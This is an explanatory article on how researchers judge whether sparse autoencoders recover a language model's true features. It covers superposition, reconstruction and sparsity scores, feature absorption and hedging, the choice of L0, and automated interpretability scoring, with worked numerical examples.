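# How to judge whether sparse autoencoders find a network's true concepts

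## Superposition, sparse autoencoders and the missing ground truth

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can understand. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained networks compute by examining their internals. Each part is a direction in the space of the larger network's activity, and researchers hope that each direction stands for a single concept the network represents, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. This is difficult to check because there is no list of the network's concepts to compare the directions with, so researchers mostly rely on indirect scores.

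### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Each layer of a neural network computes a vector of numbers called an activation. A language model computes one at each layer for every token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. In many layers, each number in the vector is the output of one neuron, so a natural way to interpret the network is to look at what makes each neuron fire. This works for some neurons, such as the curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1, but many others respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and another in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Interpretability researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

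The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out in detail and demonstrated in small artificial networks. They treat an activation as a weighted sum of feature directions:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ

Here x is the activation, a vector with d coordinates. Each f is one feature's fixed direction, and each a is how strongly that feature fires on the present input. The hypothesis adds that n is larger than d and that nearly all the a's are zero on any one input. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. The hypothesis implies that some neurons are polysemantic. The seventh neuron, for example, outputs the seventh coordinate of x, so every active feature whose direction has a nonzero seventh coordinate contributes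 to its output. Because there are more directions than neurons, some features must share neurons.

A d-dimensional space can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. Using these directions to represent features causes interference, because they overlap slightly and one active feature looks like several others that are weakly active. If features are rarely active, any two are seldom active at once, and representing more features can be worth the interference.

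Elhage and colleagues tested this tradeoff with a network small enough that they could plot its weights. They generated artificial feature values, most of them zero, passed them through a layer with fewer dimensions than features, and trained the network to reconstruct the original values. The output passed through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features, two dimensions and values that were rarely zero, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each value was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A purely linear version of the network never stored more features than it had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what carries over to real networks.

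### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case has three features in a plane, pointing outwards like the spokes of a wheel at 120° to each other:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two feature directions is −0.5. Suppose only the first feature fires, with strength 1, so that x = f₁. The dot products of x with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Applying a ReLU to these gives 1, 0, 0, which recovers the strengths of all three features exactly from the two numbers in x.

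If the first two features fire together, their sum is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the ReLU, the right two features are on, but at half their proper strength. If all three fire equally, the directions cancel and x = (0, 0), which is also the activation when nothing fires. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that no decoder can tell those two cases apart. The scheme works when features fire rarely. If each feature fires independently on 1% of inputs, then 99 in 100 of the inputs on which anything fires have a single active feature and decode perfectly.

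A polysemantic neuron is not always a sign of superposition. If two features each align with their own neuron and the pair is rotated by 45°, both neurons respond to both features, but the features' directions are still at right angles. Bricken and colleagues found another cause of polysemanticity when they tried to build language models without superposition. In a simple example, there is one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for just one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even though there is no superposition. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from each cause. The idea that a real network's activations are sums of sparse directions is a working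 assumption, and there is evidence that some features do not fit it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations really are sparse sums, one could try to recover their parts by finding a set of directions from which every activation can be rebuilt using only a few at a time. Mathematicians call this sparse dictionary learning. An SAE does it approximately, with relatively little computation.

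Training starts from a large stock of activations taken from one place in the network. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion of them, from a layer with 512 neurons. The SAE then handles each activation x in two steps:

z = σ(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a bias c, takes the dot product of the result with each row of the matrix E, adds a second bias b, and applies a function σ that sets most of the entries to zero. The output z, called the code, is a long list with one entry for each latent, or learned unit. The second line is the decoder. Each column of D is the direction of one latent, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the directions of the latents that fired, each multiplied by its entry in the code. The columns of D form the dictionary. The researcher chooses its size; Bricken and colleagues tried sizes from 512 latents to 131,072 and studied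 one of 4,096 most closely.

Training adjusts both matrices and the biases to reduce a loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(z) penalises codes with too much active, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some designs add a third term to revive latents that have stopped firing. Pressure towards sparsity is necessary because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can generally write the same activation exactly in infinitely many ways.

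The original choice for S is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values in the code. It has a known side effect. Suppose a latent has exactly the right direction for a feature that fires alone with strength a. Training then picks the code entry z that minimises (a − z)² + λz, and the minimum is at z = a − λ/2, below the true value. Much of the later work on SAE design went into removing this shrinkage, or into controlling directly how many latents fire. The variants that recur in the literature are these:

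- The ReLU SAE sets negative encoder outputs to zero and relies on an L1 penalty for sparsity.
- TopK, from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), keeps the k largest encoder outputs for each activation and trains on reconstruction error with no sparsity penalty.
- BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, fixes the average number of active latents over a batch, so that some inputs can use more than others.
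- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, below which the output is zero and above which it passes unchanged.
- Matryoshka trains nested portions of one dictionary, each of which has to reconstruct the activation by itself, and this pushes general concepts into the earliest latents.
- Matching Pursuit has no separate encoder: it picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on the remainder.

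The encoder in the first five is deliberately simple. Finding the sparsest exact code for an activation is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in general. Bricken and colleagues also worried that a more powerful solver might find features that the network itself cannot read. An encoder with one matrix and one thresholding step is roughly as powerful as the network's own layers.

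### No list of features

The loss rewards faithful reconstruction from few latents and does not refer to the f's. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) stresses that recovering a particular hidden structure is a separate outcome that needs its own test. On a real network, the true features are unknown, so there is nothing to check the recovered ones against. Even the number of features is unknown, and it can't be inferred from the size of a dictionary. Shi and colleagues cite an SAE for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million ever fired. They also cite a caution in the release notes of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, that 30 million latents would not establish the existence of 30 million features.

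Bricken and colleagues ran into this problem at the start. In most of machine learning, researchers can track progress with one number on held-out data. They looked for an equivalent and reported that they had "yet to find anything satisfactory". They had hoped the best dictionary would be the one that described the data with the least total information, but this quantity did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. Instead, they read latents by hand, counted how many were alive and how often they fired, checked reconstruction error, and tested the method on toy models whose features they had put in themselves.

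That mixture has since developed into benchmarks, but the underlying difficulty remains. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes a field in which researchers change a penalty or an activation function, show a small gain on a set of proxy metrics (scores that stand in for recovery), and then build on each other's winning versions. If the proxies rank SAEs correctly, the gains accumulate. Otherwise, researchers put effort into changes that only look better and overlook real improvements.

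Synthetic data partly solves the problem of missing ground truth. A researcher can draw the f's at random, generate activations from them, train an SAE on the activations alone and then compare its dictionary with the known answer. This comparison is exact, but it assumes that real networks' activations have the same form, which is in doubt.

### Three meanings of "true concept"

People who ask whether an SAE has found a network's true concepts may be asking about different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and circuit components among the things researchers have called "features", and attributes this variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) makes a broader distinction between the vehicle, which is something inside the model, and the content, which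 is the property of the input that the vehicle represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For judging SAEs, it helps to divide vehicles further.

One way to define a true concept is as a factor in the world that produced the data. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) start with hidden variables, such as whether an elephant is present. A function turns these variables into an image, and the network turns the image into an activation. Success would mean recovering the original variables from the activation. They concede that assuming such variables exist is controversial and close to positing a Platonic reality behind the data, and that more people would accept the weaker view that features are properties one can extract from the data. They argue that their theory works under either view.

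In most of the work on recovery, a true feature is instead one of the f's, a direction from which the activation is built, together with its pattern of firing. This definition is mathematically precise once someone has specified the f's. It is harder to say which directions in a trained network should count as features. Elhage and colleagues rejected "any function of the input" as too loose, since it would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". They also rejected "anything a human can understand" as too narrow, since a network might use a chemical regularity that nobody has described. They settled on properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

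A true concept can also be a unit that the network computes with, one that later layers use. Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which help to explain the statistics of the vectors, from features of the model, which the model's own computations use. It warns that methods that look only at activations will tend to find features of the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes use part of its definition of a feature, which must be both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. The definition leaves open the feature's geometric form.

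A direction can count as a true concept under one of these meanings but not another. When Elhage and colleagues gave a toy network two features that always fired together and too little room for both, it stored a single direction halfway between them. An SAE that returned one latent there would describe the activation correctly but miss that the input had two features. Shi and colleagues report a proof that, in suitable networks with random weights, the logical AND of any two input features can be read from the activations, even though no later layer has been trained to use it. An SAE is trained only on activations, so its latents could also reflect patterns in the text that the network doesn't use. To check for this, Bricken and colleagues switched off a latent that fires on Arabic script and confirmed that the network became worse at predicting Arabic text.

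### Measuring a match

When the true directions are known, the basic tool for comparing them with a dictionary is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions, though scores for whole dictionaries often ignore the sign. In high-dimensional spaces, chance matches are weak but not zero. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) placed 16,384 nearly random directions in 768 dimensions, and each direction's similarity to its closest neighbour averaged about 0.15.

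A dictionary's score depends on how the pairwise similarities are combined. The nearest-latent average, which *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses under the name mean maximum cosine similarity, finds the closest latent for each true feature and averages those similarities, so several features can be matched to the same latent. The matching score, or MCC (mean correlation coefficient), instead pairs features and latents one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total absolute cosine similarity, and averages over the pairs.

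For example, suppose two true features point along the first and second axes of a three-dimensional space. The SAE has learned one latent exactly halfway between them and one unrelated latent along the third axis.

| | Halfway latent | Unrelated latent |
|---|---|---|
| True feature 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| True feature 2 | 0.71 | 0 |

Each feature's nearest latent is the halfway one, so the nearest-latent average is 0.71, which looks like fair success even though the SAE has not separated the features. One-to-one matching can use that latent only once, so the other feature has to take the unrelated latent at 0. The matching score is therefore (0.71 + 0)/2, or about 0.35, which describes this SAE better.

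The matching score doesn't always penalize an SAE for missing features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso divide by the number of latents or features, whichever is smaller, so an SAE with 4,096 latents, the size they recommend for their benchmark, could score a perfect 1 while missing 12,288 of the 16,384 features.

A latent can also point in the right direction but fire on the wrong inputs. F1 measures this by treating the latent as a detector for its matched feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is active. Recall is the share of the feature's active inputs on which the latent fires. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. If the two features in the example fire independently on 10% of inputs each, and the halfway latent fires whenever either does, the latent fires on 19% of inputs. As a detector of the first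 feature, it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10/0.19, or 0.53, which gives an F1 of 0.69.

Researchers can also measure precision and recall against a human label instead of a known feature. In Bricken and colleagues' data, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic latent fired, a precision of 0.81. The latent's recall was worse. In a sample of text, it missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic latent fired on exactly those five.

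## Reconstruction error and sparsity

Researchers usually judge an SAE first by how closely it rebuilds the activations and how few latents it uses to do so.

### The standard scores

Explained variance expresses the reconstruction error as a share of the variation in the activations:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. An SAE scores 1 if every reconstruction is exact, 0 if it does only as well as returning x̄ each time, and below 0 if it does worse. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents that fire on an input.

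Explained variance weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, but a network may depend heavily on a direction along which they vary little. Researchers therefore also run the network with x̂ in place of x and measure how much its prediction loss rises. They often report the result as a percentage "recovered", relative to the loss when zeros replace the activation. This percentage can make an SAE look better than it is. Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally, 12.0 with zeros and 2.5 with the reconstructions. The SAE has recovered 95% of the loss, yet a rise of 0.5 means the model typically gives the correct next token only about 60% of the probability it gave before. A blog post, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), discusses this kind of mismatch.

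Letting more latents fire generally lowers the error, so an error figure means little without its L0. To compare two designs, researchers train several SAEs of each at different values of L0 and plot error against L0. They count one design as better if its curve lies below the other's throughout. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) described their new design in these terms in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, calling it a "Pareto improvement" over existing training methods. TopK makes the comparison easier because it controls sparsity directly, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* points out.

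These scores became standard largely because they take little compute, work on any set of activations, and need no labels or human judgement. They also measure what training optimises, so anyone who has trained an SAE already has most of them.

### From good scores to the right directions

Low reconstruction error at low L0 is useful for compressing activations, but researchers have also read it as a sign that the SAE has found the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, states the implicit reasoning: when only a few latents may fire, any misalignment between the latents and the true features should badly damage the reconstruction, so if an SAE reconstructs well, its latents must point in roughly the right directions.

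Reconstruction error and sparsity can identify a network's true features only if activations are sparse sums of features, the true dictionary scores at least as well as any other, and dictionaries far from the true one score clearly worse. The last two conditions can fail even if the first holds.

Doubts about this reasoning go back to some of the first experiments with SAEs. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) thought it plausible that an SAE could reconstruct well but recover the true features poorly. As a counterargument, they cited a proof that minimising an L1 penalty can recover sparse combinations of true features. But proofs of that kind normally assume the directions are known and work out only which ones are active, whereas an SAE has to learn the directions too.

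### A parent and a child

An example with two features shows that the true dictionary can score worse than a false one. *Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption*, an informal account of the problem, uses "animal" and "elephant". Every elephant is an animal, so the child feature (elephant) never fires without the parent feature (animal). Suppose that the parent fires on 10% of inputs and the child on 4%, both with strength 1, and that their directions f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular unit vectors.

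The true dictionary has one latent for each feature. A wrong dictionary has a latent along f₁ that fires for animals other than elephants, and a latent along f₁ + f₂ that fires for elephants.

| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents, true dictionary | Active latents, wrong dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Parent alone | 6% | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 4% | 2 | 1 |
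| Average | | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, so both have an explained variance of 1. The wrong dictionary needs fewer active latents because its elephant latent also includes the animal direction. Any positive sparsity penalty therefore gives the wrong dictionary a lower training loss.

Training can also get there by small steps. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved this with a family of dictionaries indexed by a number δ between 0 and 1. The parent latent has the encoder direction f₁ − δf₂ and the decoder direction f₁. The child latent has the encoder direction f₂ and the decoder direction f₂ + δf₁. When both features fire, the parent latent outputs 1 − δ and the child latent outputs 1, so the reconstruction is

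(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

which is exact for every δ. The average L1 penalty is 0.04 × (2 − δ) + 0.06. It falls steadily from 0.14 at δ = 0, the true dictionary, to 0.10 at δ = 1, the wrong one. Many SAEs keep their decoder directions at length 1, in which case the child latent has to fire more strongly to compensate and the final penalty is about 0.117. That is still below 0.14.

The wrong dictionary would do fairly well on the matching score. Its parent latent points in exactly the right direction, and its elephant latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the child, for an average of 0.85. The error is clearer when we look at which inputs activate the latents. The parent latent fires on only six in ten of the parent's inputs, so its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.75.

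### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues call this failure feature absorption: a latent seems to track a general concept but does not fire on some instances, where a more specific latent carries the general direction instead. They first produced it in an SAE with four latents, trained on four artificial features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature (the child) could fire only alongside another (the parent), the SAE learned the same wrong dictionary as in the elephant example. A weaker form appeared even without a strict hierarchy. When the child fired with the parent 95% of the time and alone otherwise, the parent latent still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

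They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, using the public Gemma Scope SAEs. They tested for a token's first letter, which anyone can check. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, a latent fires on tokens starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the model can spell that word. Instead, a different latent fires, one that responds to variants of "short".

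To find out whether this second latent carried the missing information, they compared it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations to detect an initial S. The "short" latent's cosine similarity with the probe direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly on this token, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" signal. Switching it off affected the model's choice of first letter far more than switching off any other latent. When they first removed the probe direction from the latent, this effect largely disappeared.

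Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Their count is probably too low because it includes only cases where the main latent does not activate at all and one other latent clearly dominates. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, so adding latents and lowering L0 to reach a better point on the trade-off curve may make it worse. It also occurred in TopK SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty. In these SAEs, using one latent to cover two features lets another latent activate, which can reduce the error elsewhere.

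The absorbed dictionary describes the data more compactly, but it does not reliably show when the general concept is present. Someone relying on a latent to flag deceptive behaviour could not tell from the reconstruction scores which instances it misses.

### Too few latents

Absorption happens when the SAE has a latent for each feature. If it has room for only one latent, minimising reconstruction error gives a direction that matches neither feature. In an SAE that uses one direction for both encoding and decoding, with the same parent and child, a latent along the parent misses the child on 4% of inputs, so the average squared error is 0.04. The best possible direction is f₁ + 0.5f₂, scaled to length 1. A latent along it fires on the same 10% of inputs, so L0 is unchanged, but the error falls to 0.02.

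Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, named this effect and showed that it can occur without a hierarchy. In their single-latent experiments, the latent mixed two features that tended to fire together unless the sparsity penalty was strong enough. When the features tended not to fire together, the latent learned one feature with a negative component of the other. A stronger penalty did not help in this case, because the negative component did not make the latent fire more often. SAEs with enough latents for both features learned correlated pairs correctly.

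A real network presumably has more features than any SAE has latents, and most features are correlated with some others, so Chanin and colleagues expected hedging to be the norm. They tested this by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and training it further, while training an unextended copy on the same text. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent should lose that part. They measured how far the old latents' directions shifted along the new ones, beyond what random directions would give. The shift was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and still above zero at 65,536, the largest size they tried. In one case, they added a single latent, which came to fire on links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use.

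Widening an SAE reduces hedging but worsens absorption. The Matryoshka design has the same tradeoff. Its nested portions reduce absorption because each must reconstruct the activation on its own, but the smallest portions are in effect very narrow SAEs, so they show hedging. Chanin and colleagues found a weighting of the portions that made the two errors nearly cancel in a toy model, but no single weighting does so in general.

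### The wrong number of active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features that are really active. The trade-off curve instead presents L0 as a choice about how much error to accept for a sparser code. They generated activations from 50 perpendicular features with correlated firing, with an average of 11 active per input, and trained BatchTopK SAEs at different L0 values. With L0 set to 11, the SAE learned the true features. At 18, many latents were correct but others were mixtures of features, and at 5, every latent was affected.

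They then built the correct dictionary by hand and limited it to 5 active latents per input. Its mean squared error was 4.88, against 2.73 for the mixed dictionary that training had found. The correct dictionary does worse because it can represent only about five of the eleven active features and leaves out the rest. A latent in the mixed dictionary recovers part of what is left out by including some of the features that usually fire with its own. It also includes features that seldom fire with its own, but with a negative sign, so a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

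On a trade-off plot, the correct dictionary therefore looks worse than the trained one at every L0 below 11, and a researcher choosing by the plot would discard it. Starting the training from a better point would not help either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so some small change to it always reduces the error. In a model with five features, two of them active on average, they set L0 to 1.8 and saw an SAE that started from the exact solution drift into mixtures of features. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* concludes that the true L0 is the only valid one.

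The main toy models have fewer features than dimensions, so they have no superposition, which is an important simplification compared with a language model. But the incentive to mix features comes from a shortage of active latents rather than from crowded directions, so there is no obvious reason why superposition would remove it.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a real network, but we can look for signs that an SAE's latents mix features. When many latents contain parts of the same features, their directions overlap more. In the toy model, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents was lowest at an L0 of 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured this similarity for SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. It rose sharply once L0 fell below roughly 200, and the SAEs with an L0 near 200 were also the best at detecting labelled concepts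 with a few latents. Many public SAEs have an L0 under 100, which is too low on this evidence.

The measure is more useful for ruling out bad values than for finding the best one. Some of its curves are nearly flat over a wide range, and its agreement with concept detection weakens at high L0. A single setting may not suit the whole dictionary, since some latents in Gemma seemed to fire too often and others too rarely at an L0 of 750.

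### High scores with few features recovered

All of these failures involve correlated features, and most also involve an SAE with the wrong width or L0. Korznikov and colleagues ran a synthetic experiment without these complications. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. Features fired independently, with about 20 active on an average input, and each activation was exactly the sum of its active features. They trained SAEs of four designs, each with the correct number of latents (3,200) and target L0 (20).

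In one version, every feature fired on 0.625% of inputs. In the other, the rates ranged from about 1 in 16 inputs to about 1 in 316,000, to imitate the rare latents that researchers see in practice. In the results below, a feature counts as recovered if its cosine similarity with its nearest latent is above 0.8.

| Design | Features recovered, equal rates | Features recovered, varied rates |
|---|---|---|
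| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

Explained variance barely reflected how many features each design recovered. With varied rates, it was about 0.71 for all four designs, even though TopK recovered several times as many features as the others. With equal rates, it was still about 0.67 for the three designs that recovered almost no features.

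In the varied case, nearly all the features that the SAEs found were among the most frequent. An SAE can score well this way because the most frequent 9% of features produce about 59% of all firings. A feature that fires on one input in 100,000 adds almost nothing to the total variance, so missing it barely lowers the SAE's score.

Frequency cannot explain the case with equal rates, but a rough calculation suggests how an SAE can reconstruct so much with the wrong directions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, all unrelated to the true features, the one closest to a given activation typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it. Subtracting its contribution removes about 12% of the activation's squared length, and repeating this 20 times would remove roughly 90%. A large enough dictionary can therefore approximate most vectors with a few well-chosen directions, even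 if those directions did not produce the data.

TopK's success shows that the equal-rate data contained enough information to find the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that limiting the number of active latents on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions than limiting the average. They doubt that this advantage carries over to language models. On real activations, TopK SAEs with randomly fixed parts were competitive with fully trained ones, as was also true of the other designs.

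A score of 0.71 could be a warning sign in this experiment, because the data contain no noise and the true features, at the right strengths, would reconstruct them perfectly. That comparison isn't possible on a real network, where nobody knows what the true dictionary would score. The experiment is also unusually crowded, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions. Real layers often have thousands of dimensions, where a random direction comes less close to any particular activation, so wrong dictionaries may score lower there.

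Korznikov and colleagues say the main limitation is that the features are independent, but argue that realistic correlations would only make recovery harder. They found the same gap between reconstruction and recovery on SynthSAEBench, whose features are correlated. They present the result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs.

### Why poor reconstruction still counts

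A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still be wrong, but poor reconstruction is also a problem, because any account of the network that relies on the latents will omit whatever is missing from x̂. This matters even for very large SAEs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that the error falls with the number of latents along a curve that includes a constant term. If the curve holds, adding latents will never capture all of the structure in the activations. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) examine what this remaining error contains in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*.

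Reconstruction is therefore a reasonable requirement if the SAE can use enough latents. The hand-built dictionary in *Sparse but Wrong* had a high error only because it was limited to 5 active latents when 11 features were active. If substituting the output of an SAE with a generous L0 still raises the network's prediction loss a lot, the SAE has probably lost something that the network uses. A negligible rise is much weaker evidence that the SAE's latents match the network's concepts. The animal and elephant latents reconstruct every activation exactly, so substituting their output would leave the network's predictions unchanged, even though the animal latent misses every elephant.

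## Judging features by whether they can be described

Reconstruction error measures a dictionary as a whole, so it can't show whether any particular latent corresponds to something in the network. Researchers therefore also examine latents one at a time and try to describe what makes each one fire. A latent that fires only on Arabic script seems more likely to be a real unit of the network than one that fires on seemingly random text.

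### From reading examples to automated scores

The simplest method is to list the passages on which a latent fires most strongly and look for a common theme. Bricken and colleagues' first condition for a useful decomposition was that researchers could describe the inputs that activate each feature, and that the description held on diverse data, including inputs written to test it.

People can find a theme in almost anything, so a more objective test is useful. In the word-intrusion task, which comes from research on topic models, a person has to find the intruder among several words that belong to one unit, such as "elephant" in "one, two, three, elephant". If people can't find the intruder, the unit has no theme they can recognise. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment, from before the current wave of SAEs, in which people's precision rose from 46% on ordinary dense word vectors to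 92% on sparse ones.

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to test, so researchers use language models instead. A common score called detection works as follows:

1. Run a large amount of text through the network and the SAE, and save passages in which the latent fires.
2. Show some of these passages to a language model, with the firing tokens marked. The model writes a short description, such as "units of measurement".
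3. Collect new passages, including some in which the latent does not fire. Give a second model the description and the unmarked passages, and ask it to predict which ones activate the latent.
4. Compare the predictions with what the latent actually did.

Suppose the test has 50 passages of each kind, and the second model correctly classifies 40 of those that activate the latent and 45 of those that don't. Its accuracy is 85%, against 50% for guessing. A description can score this well and still be much too broad. If the latent fires in only one in 1,000 passages of ordinary text, the same error rates would produce about 100 false alarms for every passage in which it fires.

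Other scores change the prediction task. In fuzzing, the second model sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether those tokens activate the latent. In simulation, it predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Researchers at OpenAI introduced simulation in 2023 for single neurons. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL reached a score of 0.8. Simulation is expensive. EleutherAI estimated that its own pipeline, which uses the simpler tasks, could interpret 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

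### What the examples leave out

The passages on which a latent fires most strongly show only part of what it does. If a latent fires strongly on Socrates and weakly on Los Angeles, a list of its top passages may include only Socrates. EleutherAI's researchers found that descriptions written from top examples alone were too narrow, and that descriptions scored better when the examples were sampled evenly from the whole range of firing strengths.

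The test passages can have the same problem. Zhang and Wang consider a latent that fires on both Socrates and Los Angeles, but on only about 0.01% of tokens overall. A random test set will probably contain neither, so the description "Socrates" gets a perfect score if the second model predicts that the latent never fires. Adding passages where the latent fires fixes this particular problem.

Missed cases are harder to catch, because a list of passages in which a latent fires leaves out those in which it should have fired but didn't. The latent in Gemma 2 2B that fires on tokens starting with S, but not on "short", would get the description "words starting with S". The second model would then wrongly predict that it fires on "short", but this lowers the score only if "short" appears in the test passages. With a few dozen test passages and a vocabulary of many thousands of words, it usually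 won't. Latents with the absorption problem can therefore get high automated scores. Scoring a latent against human labels can reveal the missed cases, but someone has to choose the concept in advance.

A low score is also ambiguous, because the latent may have no theme or the first model may have described it badly. To separate these possibilities, Paulo and Belrose removed the description in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (2026). They count a latent as interpretable if someone who has seen examples can tell activating passages from others, even without being able to put the difference into words.

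Paulo and Belrose's main test is a version of word intrusion that uses passages instead of words. The judge sees four passages that activate the latent and one that activates only other latents, all with some tokens marked, and picks the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 latents from SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. Their average accuracy was 64%, rising to 78% on passages from the strongest tenth of each latent's activations. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for about one in seven.

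Language models gave similar scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracies had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human accuracies across latents. Using models instead of people makes it practical to test many more latents, although the human benchmark comes from only two people, both of whom knew the purpose of the experiment.

Fuzzing scores, which rely on a description, had a correlation of 0.77 with human intrusion scores, about the same as a language model's intrusion scores (0.75). Detection scores also rely on a description, but their correlation was only 0.48. The choice of prediction task therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether the score uses a description.

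Paulo and Belrose also used the test to check whether a latent's meaning changes with its strength. This time, all five passages activated the same latent, but one came from a different tenth of its range. If a latent only signals whether one concept is present, weak and strong examples should look alike, and accuracy should be near the 20% expected from guessing. When four passages came from the strongest tenth and the intruder from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time. A latent for a graded quality, such as how angry a passage is, could also produce this difference, but then a strong example should stand out equally well among weak ones. Llama found the strong example among weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these latents are not both on-off and monosemantic, which someone reading only the top examples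 would miss.

### Interpretability as a stand-in for recovery

These tests measure whether people or language models can recognise a pattern in a latent's firing. Klindt and colleagues give an argument for treating that as evidence that the latent is a true feature. It has four premises:

- Every unit has an interpretability I between 0 and 1, and the score of a whole code is the average over its units.
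- The true features are maximally interpretable, so each has I = 1.
- A weighted sum of two different true features has I below 1. A unit that responds to both elephants and balls is harder to interpret than one that responds to elephants.
- Reordering the units leaves the average unchanged.

Almost any linear transformation of the true features mixes some of them and so lowers average interpretability, but reordering them does not. Klindt and colleagues infer that if a code's units are linear combinations of the true features and their average interpretability is 1, the units must be the true features in some order. The order doesn't matter because even a perfect SAE returns its latents in an arbitrary one. Researchers could then compare SAEs by average interpretability without knowing the true features.

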